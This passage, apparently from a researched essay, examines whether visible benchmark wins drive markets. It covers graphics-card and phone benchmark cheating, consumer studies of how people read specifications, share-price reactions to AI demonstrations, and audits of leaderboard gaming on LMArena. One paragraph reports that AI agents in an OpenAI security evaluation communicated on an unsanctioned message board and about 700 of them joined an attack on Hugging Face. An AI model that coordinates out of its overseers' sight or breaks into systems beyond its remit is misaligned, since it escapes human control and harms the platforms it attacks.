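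Ten days after the audit, Futuremark withdrew the accusation. Its joint statement with Nvidia, which TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA* (2003) printed, called the driver's design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". The dispute had a real technical basis. Nvidia's chip could calculate with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers and ATI's used 24-bit numbers, so no setting made the two do exactly the same work. That difference might justify rewriting the water effect to suit Nvidia's chip, but it does not justify cutting off the sky, which works only if the driver knows in advance where the camera will point.

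The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) suggested that the company could not afford a fight with Nvidia. Hardware manufacturers helped fund 3DMark through fees for the testing programme, which Nvidia had left some months earlier. Esposito and Zhang's model of developers who try to influence a benchmark's content fits this episode reasonably well, but here the pressure may also have affected what the benchmark's maker was willing to say about a customer.

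### Phones that recognised the test

Ten years later, a user of the Beyond3D forum noticed something similar in Samsung's Galaxy S4. Klug and Lal Shimpi (2013) checked the claim in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, using a version of the phone with Samsung's own processor. The graphics chip ran at 532 megahertz in certain benchmarks but at only 480 in every game they tried. It ran at the higher speed in one benchmark but not in a newer edition with the same low-level tests, so they could compare the two directly. The phone drew 13.9% more triangles per second in the older edition. They also found a list of benchmark names and the label "BenchmarkBooster" in the phone's software. *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4* (Lal Shimpi and Klug, 2013) reported Samsung's reply that 533 megahertz was the normal maximum and that the phone lowered it for some games that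 might overload the chip.

Samsung was not the only manufacturer doing this. In October, *They're (Almost) All Dirty* (Lal Shimpi and Klug, 2013), by the same two reviewers, listed 13 devices, eight of which raised the main processor to full speed as soon as they detected at least one benchmark. The reviewers wrote that every manufacturer they had worked with except Apple and Motorola had shipped at least one such device. The gains were small, at up to 5% on their processor tests and less than 10% on their graphics tests.

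Other tests gave larger figures. Ars Technica renamed the benchmark Geekbench 3 "Stealthbench" and found that Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 scored 20% higher when it recognised the original name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Accused of Manipulating Benchmarks Again*. The two results are compatible because a processor normally takes a moment to reach full speed, so holding it at its maximum throughout raises scores more on a benchmark made of many short tasks.

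The founder of the company that makes Geekbench added a detector for benchmark boosting to the program and analysed thousands of results that users had uploaded. In *Combatting Benchmark Boosting*, Poole (2014) named ten Samsung and Sony devices and excluded their affected results from the public chart. Samsung removed the boost in its next major software update. In 2019 it settled a lawsuit over the Galaxy S4 by agreeing to a $2.8 million fund and promising not to use such code for three years. Android Authority's *Samsung will pay Galaxy S4 owners $10 for benchmark cheating* (2019) gives a total of $13.4 million, but the rest is the value that the settlement placed on the promise. The settlement covered only people who had bought one version of the phone in California between April and July 2013 (Honaker, 2019), and each could claim up to $10. A penalty this small would hardly affect a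 company of Samsung's size, especially six years after the sale.

The practice became less common after 2013 but did not disappear. In 2018 the Honor Play, from a brand of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, drew 127 frames per second in a graphics test when it detected the benchmark and 67 when it did not. Frumusanu and Cutress (2018), in *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour*, found that its power use also rose from 4.4 watts to 8.6 when it detected the benchmark. The phone could reach the higher speed, but only by producing more heat than Huawei allowed in normal use. UL, the testing company that by then owned 3DMark, compared scores from the public benchmark with scores from a version that manufacturers had never seen. The public version gave scores up to 47% higher, according to CDRinfo, and UL removed four Huawei and Honor models from its rankings.

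Wang Chenglu, the head of software at Huawei's consumer business, told the reviewers that other Chinese manufacturers published unrealistic scores and that Huawei "cannot stay silent". If so, Huawei was inflating its scores partly to keep up with competitors. In the 2013 tests, all the leading phones from manufacturers that engaged in the practice had boosted scores on a benchmark called Vellamo. None gained much advantage, but any company that stopped alone would have lost ground. *UL Delists Huawei Devices Due To Inaccurate Benchmarks* (Frumusanu, 2018) reported that Huawei promised to have outsiders verify the figures in its future presentations and planned to let users switch on the faster mode themselves. The problem has continued since then, and in April 2026 UL announced the delisting of another phone, the REDMAGIC 11 Pro.

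These cases are good evidence that companies expected scores to sell products, since they risked embarrassment to raise them by a few per cent. They are weaker evidence that companies diverted much engineering effort to benchmarks. A list of benchmark names takes little work to write, and Lal Shimpi and Klug called the effort minimal. They had warned in July of an arms race that would take engineers away from improving the phones, but what reviewers found later could be the work of a small team. The Pentium 4 took years of work by a large part of Intel's engineering staff, but Intel's motives are harder to establish.

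### Buyers who follow the number

Manufacturers' belief that numbers help sell products has experimental support. Hsee, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Specification Seeking*, ran five studies of how specifications affect preferences. In the best known, they showed students at a Chinese university two versions of one photograph, edited so that one was sharper and the other had more vivid colours. They said that the versions came from two cameras and that the students would never print a picture larger than the sample, so the students could judge for themselves everything that was supposed to matter.

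Without any specifications, 26% of participants chose the camera with the sharper picture. When Hsee and colleagues told another group that this camera had 4 megapixels and the other had 2, the share rose to 75%, according to Time's *Swaying Shoppers*. When they gave another group the resolution as the number of dots along the diagonal, about 2,900 for the sharper camera, 51% chose it.

At least part of the rise to 75% seems to come from the size of the numbers. Students might also have reasonably assumed that the camera with more megapixels had a better lens, as is often true in shops. But the diagonal count describes the same sensor, so it should support the same inference. For pictures of the same shape, 4 million pixels against 2 million is about 2,900 dots against 2,000 on the diagonal. This lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.4, and the preference for the sharper camera fell with it.

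Another study used no information from the manufacturer. People compared a softer towel with a better-looking one, and 57% preferred the softer one. A second group first drew a circle for each towel, making the circle larger for the softer towel, and estimated the circles' areas. In this group, 83% chose the softer towel, although the only new numbers were their own estimates.

AI developers face a similar choice of units. They can describe a model's rise from 90% to 95% on a test as a gain of five points or as a halving of its errors. If buyers of AI respond as the students did, the second description will sell more subscriptions without any change in the model. The camera study makes this plausible, but a hospital choosing software may not behave like a student choosing between photographs.

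In the last two studies, Hsee and colleagues found that specifications had more effect on which product people chose than on how much they liked it. A buyer can therefore choose a product for its specifications and enjoy it no more than the alternative. The buyer may never find out, since few people buy both products and compare them at home.

### Buyers who want every feature

Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005) found in *Feature Fatigue* that participants gave more weight to what a device could do before using it, and more weight to how easy it was to operate afterwards. In one study, participants at first leaned toward a digital video player with 21 features over one with seven, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?* College students who tried video and music devices, including those who knew the most about technology, ended up preferring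 the simplest ones. Rust told Entrepreneur's *Create a Product Your Customers Will Want* that the researchers had not expected experts to be affected too.

Based on these results, Thompson and colleagues modeled how a manufacturer chooses the number of features. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose that *n* features provide a benefit of 6√*n*, so that each new feature adds less than the one before. Each feature also makes the product harder to use, which lowers satisfaction by 1, but shoppers take only 0.6 of this into account. Before the sale, the product's appeal is 6√*n* − 0.6*n*, which is highest at 25 features. Satisfaction after the sale is 6√*n* − *n*, which is highest at nine. A manufacturer that cares only about the first sale will include 25 features, and its customers' satisfaction will be 5 instead of the possible 9. If it gives equal weight to the first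 sale and to later satisfaction, it will include 14. Thompson and colleagues' own model also implies fewer features as future sales become more important.

The researchers recommended letting people use a product before they buy it. Rust advised shoppers to try several products first (Smith School of Business, 2006), and their advice to companies included longer trials and market research with working prototypes (CBS News, *Defeating Feature Fatigue*, 2006).

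Product trials would do less for the students in the camera study, who had already seen both pictures. Trials help more when buyers lack experience of a product, such as a device with confusing menus, than when they have that experience but trust the specifications more. A business that tests an AI model on its own documents can still make the students' mistake if it then picks the model with the better public score.

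Later research has mostly extended these findings. A press release from the University of Chicago Press describes experiments by Myungwoo Nam, Jing Wang and Angela Lee on phones, cameras, music players and laptops, in which less knowledgeable buyers tended to choose based on easily compared differences. In 2022 Yang, Li and Hsee proposed "relevance insensitivity" as a common framework for many consumer biases, according to a list of publications at CKGSB, a Chinese business school. Neither work directly replicates the camera study. Both original papers drew at least partly on students, and the participants had little at stake, so the papers are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in a real market.

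### How closely AI resembles these markets

AI developers that depend on subscription renewals should be less tempted than camera makers were to sacrifice everyday quality for a higher number. Someone who bought a disappointing camera in 2005 usually kept it for years, while a chatbot subscriber can cancel at the end of the month and try a rival the same day. But Hsee's results with students suggest that people may follow a number even when their own experience gives them no reason to.

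AI products are also much more general than cameras, which makes the comparison harder. A photographer can judge a camera's pictures in an afternoon, but nobody can try a chatbot on everything it might be asked to do, so AI buyers may depend on published scores even more than camera buyers did. Feature fatigue is probably a smaller problem, because a chatbot can learn to translate Welsh without adding a button or a menu, as each new function on a video player did. The iPod, which the feature researchers praised for doing one thing well, eventually lost its market to phones that did hundreds of things through a simple screen.

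The biggest difference between AI and consumer hardware seems to be that AI has business customers who run trials, but hardware had professional buyers too. Futuremark noted that computer manufacturers relied heavily on 3DMark scores, though they could easily have tested graphics cards on real games. A common score takes little effort to use and is easy to defend to a manager. Sellers also care about it even if only some buyers look at it. How much protection business customers offer depends on whether they act on their own trials, as many of Anthropic's seem to.

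Cheating may be harder to expose in AI. Reviewers caught ATI, Samsung and others by renaming a program and running the same workload again, which took a few hours. A language model has no file listing benchmark names for an outsider to find. An investigator has to write new questions of equal difficulty, and the developer can then dispute whether they are equal. Developers can also submit a specially tuned version of a model to a leaderboard, which is closer to what the phone makers did than to what Intel did.

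The hardware races also produced things people wanted. The Pentium 4 introduced instructions for processing several numbers at once, which later became standard in PCs, and a method of running two tasks on one processor core, which Intel later revived in better designs. Phone makers learned to merge pixels, and ATI's work on *Quake III* sped up other games. Pursuing a mathematics record may have similar benefits. However, Intel could compare the Pentium 4's approach with another because it had paid a separate team to design an efficient laptop chip. An AI developer that puts nearly all its researchers on visible capabilities would have no such alternative.

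Investors matter more in AI than they did in these older markets. Intel and Samsung were profitable and could pay for new products out of sales, so their main audience was buyers who would use the products. OpenAI needs outside capital to cover its losses. Many investors never use a model for the work its customers do, so they do not directly experience the correction that Thompson and colleagues observed after use. They learn whether customers are satisfied from sales and renewals, months after a demonstration. Share prices may show how much investors pay for a demonstration in the meantime, which the consumer experiments cannot.

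## Market reactions to public AI demonstrations

Share prices can change within minutes of a public event, so they give a quick but rough estimate of what investors think a demonstration is worth. Prices also move for unrelated reasons, and a company that demonstrates a better product may deserve a higher price. A single famous episode is therefore weaker evidence about the first link, that visible wins bring in money, than an average over dozens of model releases.

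### Deep Blue and Watson

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. IBM's *Deep Blue* calls it the first computer system to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament conditions. The machine ran 32 processors in parallel and examined about 200 million positions a second. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* credits the publicity with raising IBM's share price, which added billions of dollars to the company's value, and reports that supercomputer sales boomed.

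Most large American companies gained value in May 1997. The S&P 500 rose by about 6% that month, and IBM was worth roughly $80 billion, so it would have gained nearly $5 billion just by matching the index, even without the chess match. IBM also split its shares that month, which tends to attract buyers. The match was surely good advertising, but a gain of billions was about normal for a company of IBM's size in a month when the market was rising.

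After its match against Kasparov, IBM retired Deep Blue and moved the engineers to other work. According to EBSCO, it did so because it knew it could not improve on its position. If IBM had wanted a better chess player, it could have accepted Kasparov's request for a rematch. Much of the engineering was still useful beyond the match, though, because Deep Blue belonged to a line of parallel computers that IBM was already selling.

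In a match broadcast in February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* IBM's share price is a poor measure of the market's reaction, because the producers had recorded the match a month earlier in front of an audience that included IBM staff. The win had commercial effects for years afterward. Hospitals signed up for versions of Watson designed to advise doctors, and from 2015 IBM spent about $4 billion on health-data companies for a new Watson Health division. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project that it never used with patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of the division's assets, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

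The quiz win helped IBM reach customers that an unknown product could not have reached, which supports the first link, but it did not keep them. Quiz questions have short, known answers, and IBM could tune Watson on thousands of old ones. In cancer care, patient records are incomplete, doctors disagree about the best treatment, and outcomes may take years to appear. Hospitals were buying something close to a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase, because of a capability they had seen demonstrated. The market took about a decade to correct.

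### Google's error and its edited video

Economists usually separate an event's effect on a share from the movement of the whole market by calculating an *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a ground-based telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 7.7% that day, wiping out about $100 billion in market value. The S&P 500 fell about 1.1%. A share's abnormal return is the part not explained by its usual drift (α) or by how strongly it moves with the market (β). If β is 1.1 and α is close to zero, the market explains a fall of 1.2% and leaves an abnormal return of −6.5%.

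That is a very large movement for one day, but the formula cannot separate the effects of several pieces of news. Microsoft had shown a new version of Bing, built on OpenAI's technology, the day before, and Google's event in Paris on the day itself told investors little about when Bard would be ready. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including wrong figures from the accounts of the clothing company Gap, but its shares had no comparable fall when a blogger pointed them out the following week. Investors were probably worried about Google's search business, and the telescope mistake gave them a reason to sell.

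In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to chat aloud with someone drawing a duck. Google's staff had in fact given the model still images and written prompts. In a note under the video, Google disclosed only that it had reduced the delays and shortened the replies. Alphabet's shares rose about 5% the day after the launch and fell only a little over 1% the next day, when the editing was widely known.

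Investors may have cared more about the benchmark scores Google announced at the launch than about the video. Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini's score drew on 32 attempts at each question, while GPT-4's came from a single attempt after five worked examples. Tested the same way as GPT-4, Gemini scored 83.7%, which was lower than GPT-4's score. GPT-4 scored 87.3% with the 32-attempt method, so Gemini's lead was smaller than the announced figures suggested. Google published all four scores in a technical report, where a specialist could find them.

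Alphabet thus lost far more market value around one wrong sentence about a telescope than around a heavily edited film. The two episodes give incompatible estimates of the market's penalty for a misleading demonstration.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. A week later, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, fell 17%. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) cites a press estimate that the fall cost shareholders a record $589 billion. Investors apparently feared that developers would need fewer chips if a little-known company could build a strong model cheaply.

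DeepSeek had published its low training costs in December, and American markets were open for four full days between the model's release and the fall in share prices. Over the weekend just before the fall, DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Investors may have ignored the technical report and reacted to the chatbot's popularity, as the first link would predict. It may also have taken engineers a few days to try the model and convince others that it was good. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the day after the fall, which suggests that at least some of the selling was hasty.

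The episode is odd evidence that the stock market rewards demonstrations, because DeepSeek had no listed shares and gained users instead. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), DeepSeek's two main models accounted for up to 75.6% of open-model use on OpenRouter in June 2025, but their share had fallen to 31.1% by January 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, and open models are those whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download.

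### Averages over many releases

A study of many events can average out unrelated news. Suppose chance typically moves a five-day return by 4%. The average of 29 returns then has a chance error of 4%/√29, or about 0.7%. An effect of 2%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance in one case, becomes fairly clear in the average.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) conducted the largest such study of shares, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They used data on 380 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenRouter's customers bought between January 2024 and April 2026, and combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure of AI demand. They estimated each company's exposure by how closely its shares had moved with this measure over the previous 13 weeks, then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth around 29 releases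 by five leading developers and 36 releases by others.

The most exposed companies gained 1.7% more than the least exposed over the five trading days after a leading developer's release. Adjusting for standard patterns in share returns, such as those linked to company size and recent performance, reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Releases by other developers had smaller effects. The gap began to open before the leading developers' releases, perhaps because of leaks or because developers tend to release models when AI shares are already doing well.

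These gains went mostly to companies that had not demonstrated anything. The S&P 500 company with the highest exposure was AppLovin, which sells advertising software, and the travel company Expedia also ranked high. Technology companies as a group had almost no exposure, and OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned throughout the period. Borri and colleagues therefore measured what investors think AI progress will do to other businesses.

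The exposed companies also did better in weeks without a big release. Their average lead was 0.60% a week across all weeks and 0.34% when Borri and colleagues excluded weeks with a release by a leading developer. A good part of the gain built up gradually, which is consistent with investors also responding to the spread of AI through the economy.

Björkegren came closer to testing whether the size of a visible win matters. The study tracks interest rates on long-term government bonds for 15 trading days before and after each of 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025. Rates on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around releases of open ones. Splitting the releases by their score on the voting leaderboard LMArena, or by their distance from the leader at the time, did not consistently explain the movements.

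If investors mainly responded to records, releases with high scores should have affected bond rates differently from other releases. But open and closed releases pushed rates in opposite directions, so a real effect of scores could have cancelled out within each group. Bond rates are also an indirect measure, since they reflect beliefs about growth and inflation over decades, and a developer earns nothing when they fall. Björkegren looked at technology shares too, but the results were too noisy to interpret.

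Investors seem to distinguish between companies when they react to AI news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines abnormal returns from the day before to the day after each of several AI news events in early 2026. Around the event of 24 February, shares fell most sharply in companies whose revenue was most directly threatened, while others moved much less. The paper presents this as exploratory because it covers only a few events. Still, investors who sell one software company's shares and keep another's are considering how an AI system could affect each company's sales, since investors who were simply impressed by a demonstration would presumably be less selective.

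None of these designs compares a visible improvement with an equally valuable one that outsiders cannot see, which is necessary to test the first link. A researcher could find pairs of releases that customers later rated equally useful, one with a record score and one without, and compare how each affected its developer's funding. Funding rounds are hard to study because there are few of them, they take weeks to negotiate, and the investors usually see private accounts. Daily share prices now exist for Anthropic, which will help.

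### How developers launch models in 2026

A typical announcement still centres on a table comparing the new model with its rivals. The developer chooses which benchmarks to include. It also chooses how many attempts each model gets and how long each can run, and these settings can affect the results as much as they did for Gemini.

Launches also feature small games that a model has written from a single prompt. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 in August 2025 included a browser game about a jumping ball. These games are persuasive because visitors can play them immediately and see that they work without any technical knowledge. They are much less informative about programming as a job, because a player cannot tell how many attempts the company discarded or whether another programmer could add a second level without breaking the first.

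In 2026 AI companies added solved problems and security feats to the games and tables of results they already used as demonstrations. In April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software vulnerabilities. Over the following months Anthropic and OpenAI each announced mathematical breakthroughs. A famous problem is an unusually good demonstration because nobody can accuse the company of choosing an easy test, and newspapers will report the result even if few of their readers can follow it.

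Rivals influence the timing. AkitaOnRails' *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads* (2026) repeats the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's account that, after hearing a rumour that Anthropic had solved a major problem, OpenAI rushed a team onto the same kind of work to avoid falling behind. The blog is openly hostile to the companies, and Buckmaster was working with an Anthropic mathematician and is in dispute with OpenAI over credit. If the account is right, it also supports the second link, because OpenAI reassigned people in response to a demonstration that a competitor had not yet given.

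Share offerings give companies another reason to time their announcements. American securities rules limit how a company may promote its shares before an offering, but let it keep publishing ordinary factual information for customers. It can therefore still launch a product that investors will read about, even when it cannot publish an optimistic forecast for them. Anthropic went public in November 2026, the same month in which one of its mathematicians released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. This could easily be a coincidence, because leading developers set new records so often that any listing is bound to fall near one. To show deliberate timing, researchers would need to find several companies that announced more before their offerings than in other months, and few AI developers have listed yet.

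### Are the demonstrations exaggerated?

Industry critics Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, director of a computational linguistics laboratory at the University of Washington, think the events of summer 2026 were mostly marketing. Their column *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* appeared in MIT Technology Review on 22 September. Its Japanese edition, *「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), describes a pattern in which a company makes a dramatic claim, the press repeats it, and specialists then find something less remarkable.

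Gebru and Bender's main examples are hacking and mathematics. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security evaluation. Experts whom Gebru and Bender cite blamed OpenAI's neglect of basic security practices more than any independence of the models, according to InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026). Their column also reports that mathematicians who were at first impressed by OpenAI's announcement later found the results less new than they had seemed, and that some accused the company of plagiarism. It cites a statement in which hundreds of mathematicians warned that the industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate.

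Gebru and Bender also object to terms such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models", which they argue advertise a product as superhuman while shifting responsibility from the company to its software. Bianet's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), highlights this argument. Gebru repeated the point in October, saying that company leaders were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing unreliable systems, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026).

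Many of the results are real. A computer has checked every step of OpenAI's main proofs, and a dispute over credit for a proof does not make it wrong. The evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face incident in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Poor security helps explain why they could do this, but the agents still coordinated, and a company that wanted to look competent is unlikely to have staged the episode.

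Gebru and Bender make a stronger argument when they explain why so many demonstrations involve programming and mathematics. According to InternetUA's summary of their column, these fields are convenient for tuning models because a proposed answer can be checked. This explanation could be true even if every proof is correct. It suggests that impressive results in checkable fields may be a poor guide to a model's ability in law or medicine, where nobody can check the answers automatically.

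Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that accuracy is the wrong thing to debate, because hype helps the industry concentrate money and power and would do so even if it described AI correctly. The first link does not depend on accuracy either. Investors could overpay for visible wins relative to hidden ones even if every win were genuine, so proof that the results hold would not refute the link. Exaggerated results would establish it only if the exaggeration brought in money.

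### What customers do after a launch

Customers who pay per use leave a record of which models they return to. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three model releases in early 2025. Each launch quickly got customers to try the new model, and demand settled within a few weeks.

Customers, however, continued to use Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini scored higher on a coding benchmark and cost less. On the benchmark, Aider polyglot, Gemini scored 72.9% and Claude scored 60.4% without its extended reasoning mode. Gemini cost $1.25 per million tokens of input, against $3 for Claude. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the benchmark did not measure, but that brand loyalty or better integration with coding tools could also explain the result. The comparison is not entirely fair to Gemini, since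 OpenRouter first offered it in a free version with limits on use.

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, with one version ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard. *The ATOM Report* shows Meta's share of open-model use on hosting services falling from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek had already taken some of those customers before the release, so Llama 4 may not be the only cause of the decline, but its high ranking did not bring the customers back.

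Over a longer period, use and scores do go together. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched LMArena ratings with OpenRouter traffic up to September 2026 and found that models within 150 points of the leader received 70% of the tokens. That is a generous definition of being close. In the standard formula for such ratings, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of votes equal to

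1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

which is about 70% when *d* is 150. A customer can therefore choose a model that loses seven comparisons in ten and still count as someone who follows the leaders.

Being first also seems to matter less than it did. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. Raman and colleagues calculated an effective number of developers, which is 2 for two developers with equal market shares but about 1.2 if one has 90% of the market and the other 10%. On OpenRouter, this number grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. If the leaderboard's winner had taken all the customers, it would have stayed close to 1.

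The same study also bears on the second link, because it found that developers improved most in the categories where they trailed. Each additional 10 points behind the best rival was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement in the next release. One would expect this pattern if companies watch the leaderboard, but also if they fix whatever their customers complain about, and Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused it.

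*State of AI* (2026), based on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that models priced 10% lower get only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. It interprets this as users' loyalty to models they trust where mistakes have serious consequences. Reputation from an impressive launch could produce the same pattern, though it would have to last through months of daily use.

All this evidence comes from one marketplace, which Borri and colleagues estimate handles about 2% of the world's AI use. Its customers are mostly programmers, and 70% of accounts use models from at least two providers, so they can easily compare models. They resemble businesses that run trials before they buy, so their behaviour is good evidence that the first link is weak for such buyers. Their behaviour is almost no evidence about the hundreds of millions of people who use one free chatbot and have never tried another.

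### A score that Moonshot gave up

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. The removal lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This suggests that Moonshot cared about more than visible capability.

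Moonshot gave up 9.5 points but still had a large improvement to announce, since the new model scored 48 points above the previous Kimi model's 33%. Hacking is also an unusual skill because a high score may worry governments and corporate customers as much as it impresses them, especially if the model is open and the developer cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded it. Moonshot also publicized both scores, which turned a safety measure into something outsiders could admire. The case would be stronger evidence against the first link if Moonshot had given up points in mathematics for an improvement in reliability that it could not advertise.

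## Audits of AI leaderboards and benchmark scores

Moonshot published its own hacking scores, as most developers do. Anyone who relies on such scores needs to know whether the developer picked the best of many results and whether the model had already seen the questions. Several audits have examined both problems since 2025, although most of the auditors had a commercial interest in the outcome.

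### From votes to ratings

The leaderboard that has attracted the most scrutiny is Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors choose between replies from two unnamed models. Arena could simply rank models by the percentage of these battles they win, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then look too good. It uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

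P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

A model of strength 3 should therefore beat a model of strength 1 in 75% of their battles. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. On this scale, the model of strength 3 leads by 191 points.

Two models can be compared even if they have never faced each other in a battle. If A is three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, then A is six times as strong as C and should win six of every seven battles between them. This inference is reliable only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's battles, the mix of questions stays much the same, and a chain of battles connects every model to every other.

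Chance also affects every score. For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is roughly 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or about 8 points after 2,000. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks next to each model's position, based on how much the models' margins of error overlap.

### Private tests before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough audit of Arena. They combined records of about two million battles with the leaderboard's history, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles themselves in early 2025 to look for unreleased models that developers were testing under false names.

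Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose language models compete on Arena. They disclose this and write that they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. When they asked Arena's organisers about it in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested the most private models, with 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before the company released Llama 4 in April 2025 and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could see how all its versions scored and publish only the best result.

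The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second on Arena was not the one that people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection and added the public version, which came 32nd. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model had the combination of abilities that the published scores described.

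Meta tuned a model to please Arena's voters, which is direct evidence that developers shift effort toward visible wins. But nobody outside Meta knows how much work the tuning took, and the company released a different model to the public.

### The best of 27 scores

Even without special tuning, a developer gains by testing many versions and publishing one score. Suppose it tests 27 versions that are all equally good. Their scores still differ by chance, and the highest of 27 random errors lies, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 8 points, the best score overstates the model's true rating by

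2.0 × 8 = 16 points

The first few tests bring most of the benefit. The multiplier is 0.56 with two versions, 1.54 with ten, and 2.25 with 50. A 16-point lead is hard for a user to notice, since it means winning about 52% of battles, but it can move a model past several rivals when scores are close.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that can hide the lower score benefits from this noise.

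The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena calculates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the larger estimate depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary.

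The estimates rest on different assumptions about how much the versions' scores vary. Using the multipliers above, a gain of 100 points from ten versions implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, a gain of 50 from 20 versions implies about 27, and LMArena's figure implies about 5. Chance alone should produce about 6 points of variation after 3,000 votes, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable for identical models. The larger gains are possible only if the versions differ in quality or receive far fewer votes.

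If the versions do differ, part of the gain is real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and the chance error is still 8. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 8²) = 17 points, and the best of 27 scores is about 34 points above the average. On average, 15²/17², or 78%, of this lead reflects a better model. The developer has therefore gained about 26.5 points by finding a version that voters prefer and 7.5 by luck.

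According to The Decoder, Arena's organisers defend private testing by saying that if it helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This argument is sound but limited, because the 26.5 points measure only what Arena's voters like. A developer that chooses between versions by votes might reject the more factually accurate one because its replies are less entertaining.

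Developers often have to choose between versions of a model that perform similarly in internal tests. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B to the leaderboard, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. When internal tests leave a choice this close, the company may release the version with the better leaderboard score, so commercial pressure can change the product even if no researchers are reassigned.

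LMArena is right that the unearned points fade as new votes arrive. If a model launches with 2,000 votes and a score 16 points too high, the error falls to 8 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.6 points after 18,000. But scores get the most attention from journalists and investors on launch day, when the error is largest.

### Unequal access to users' questions

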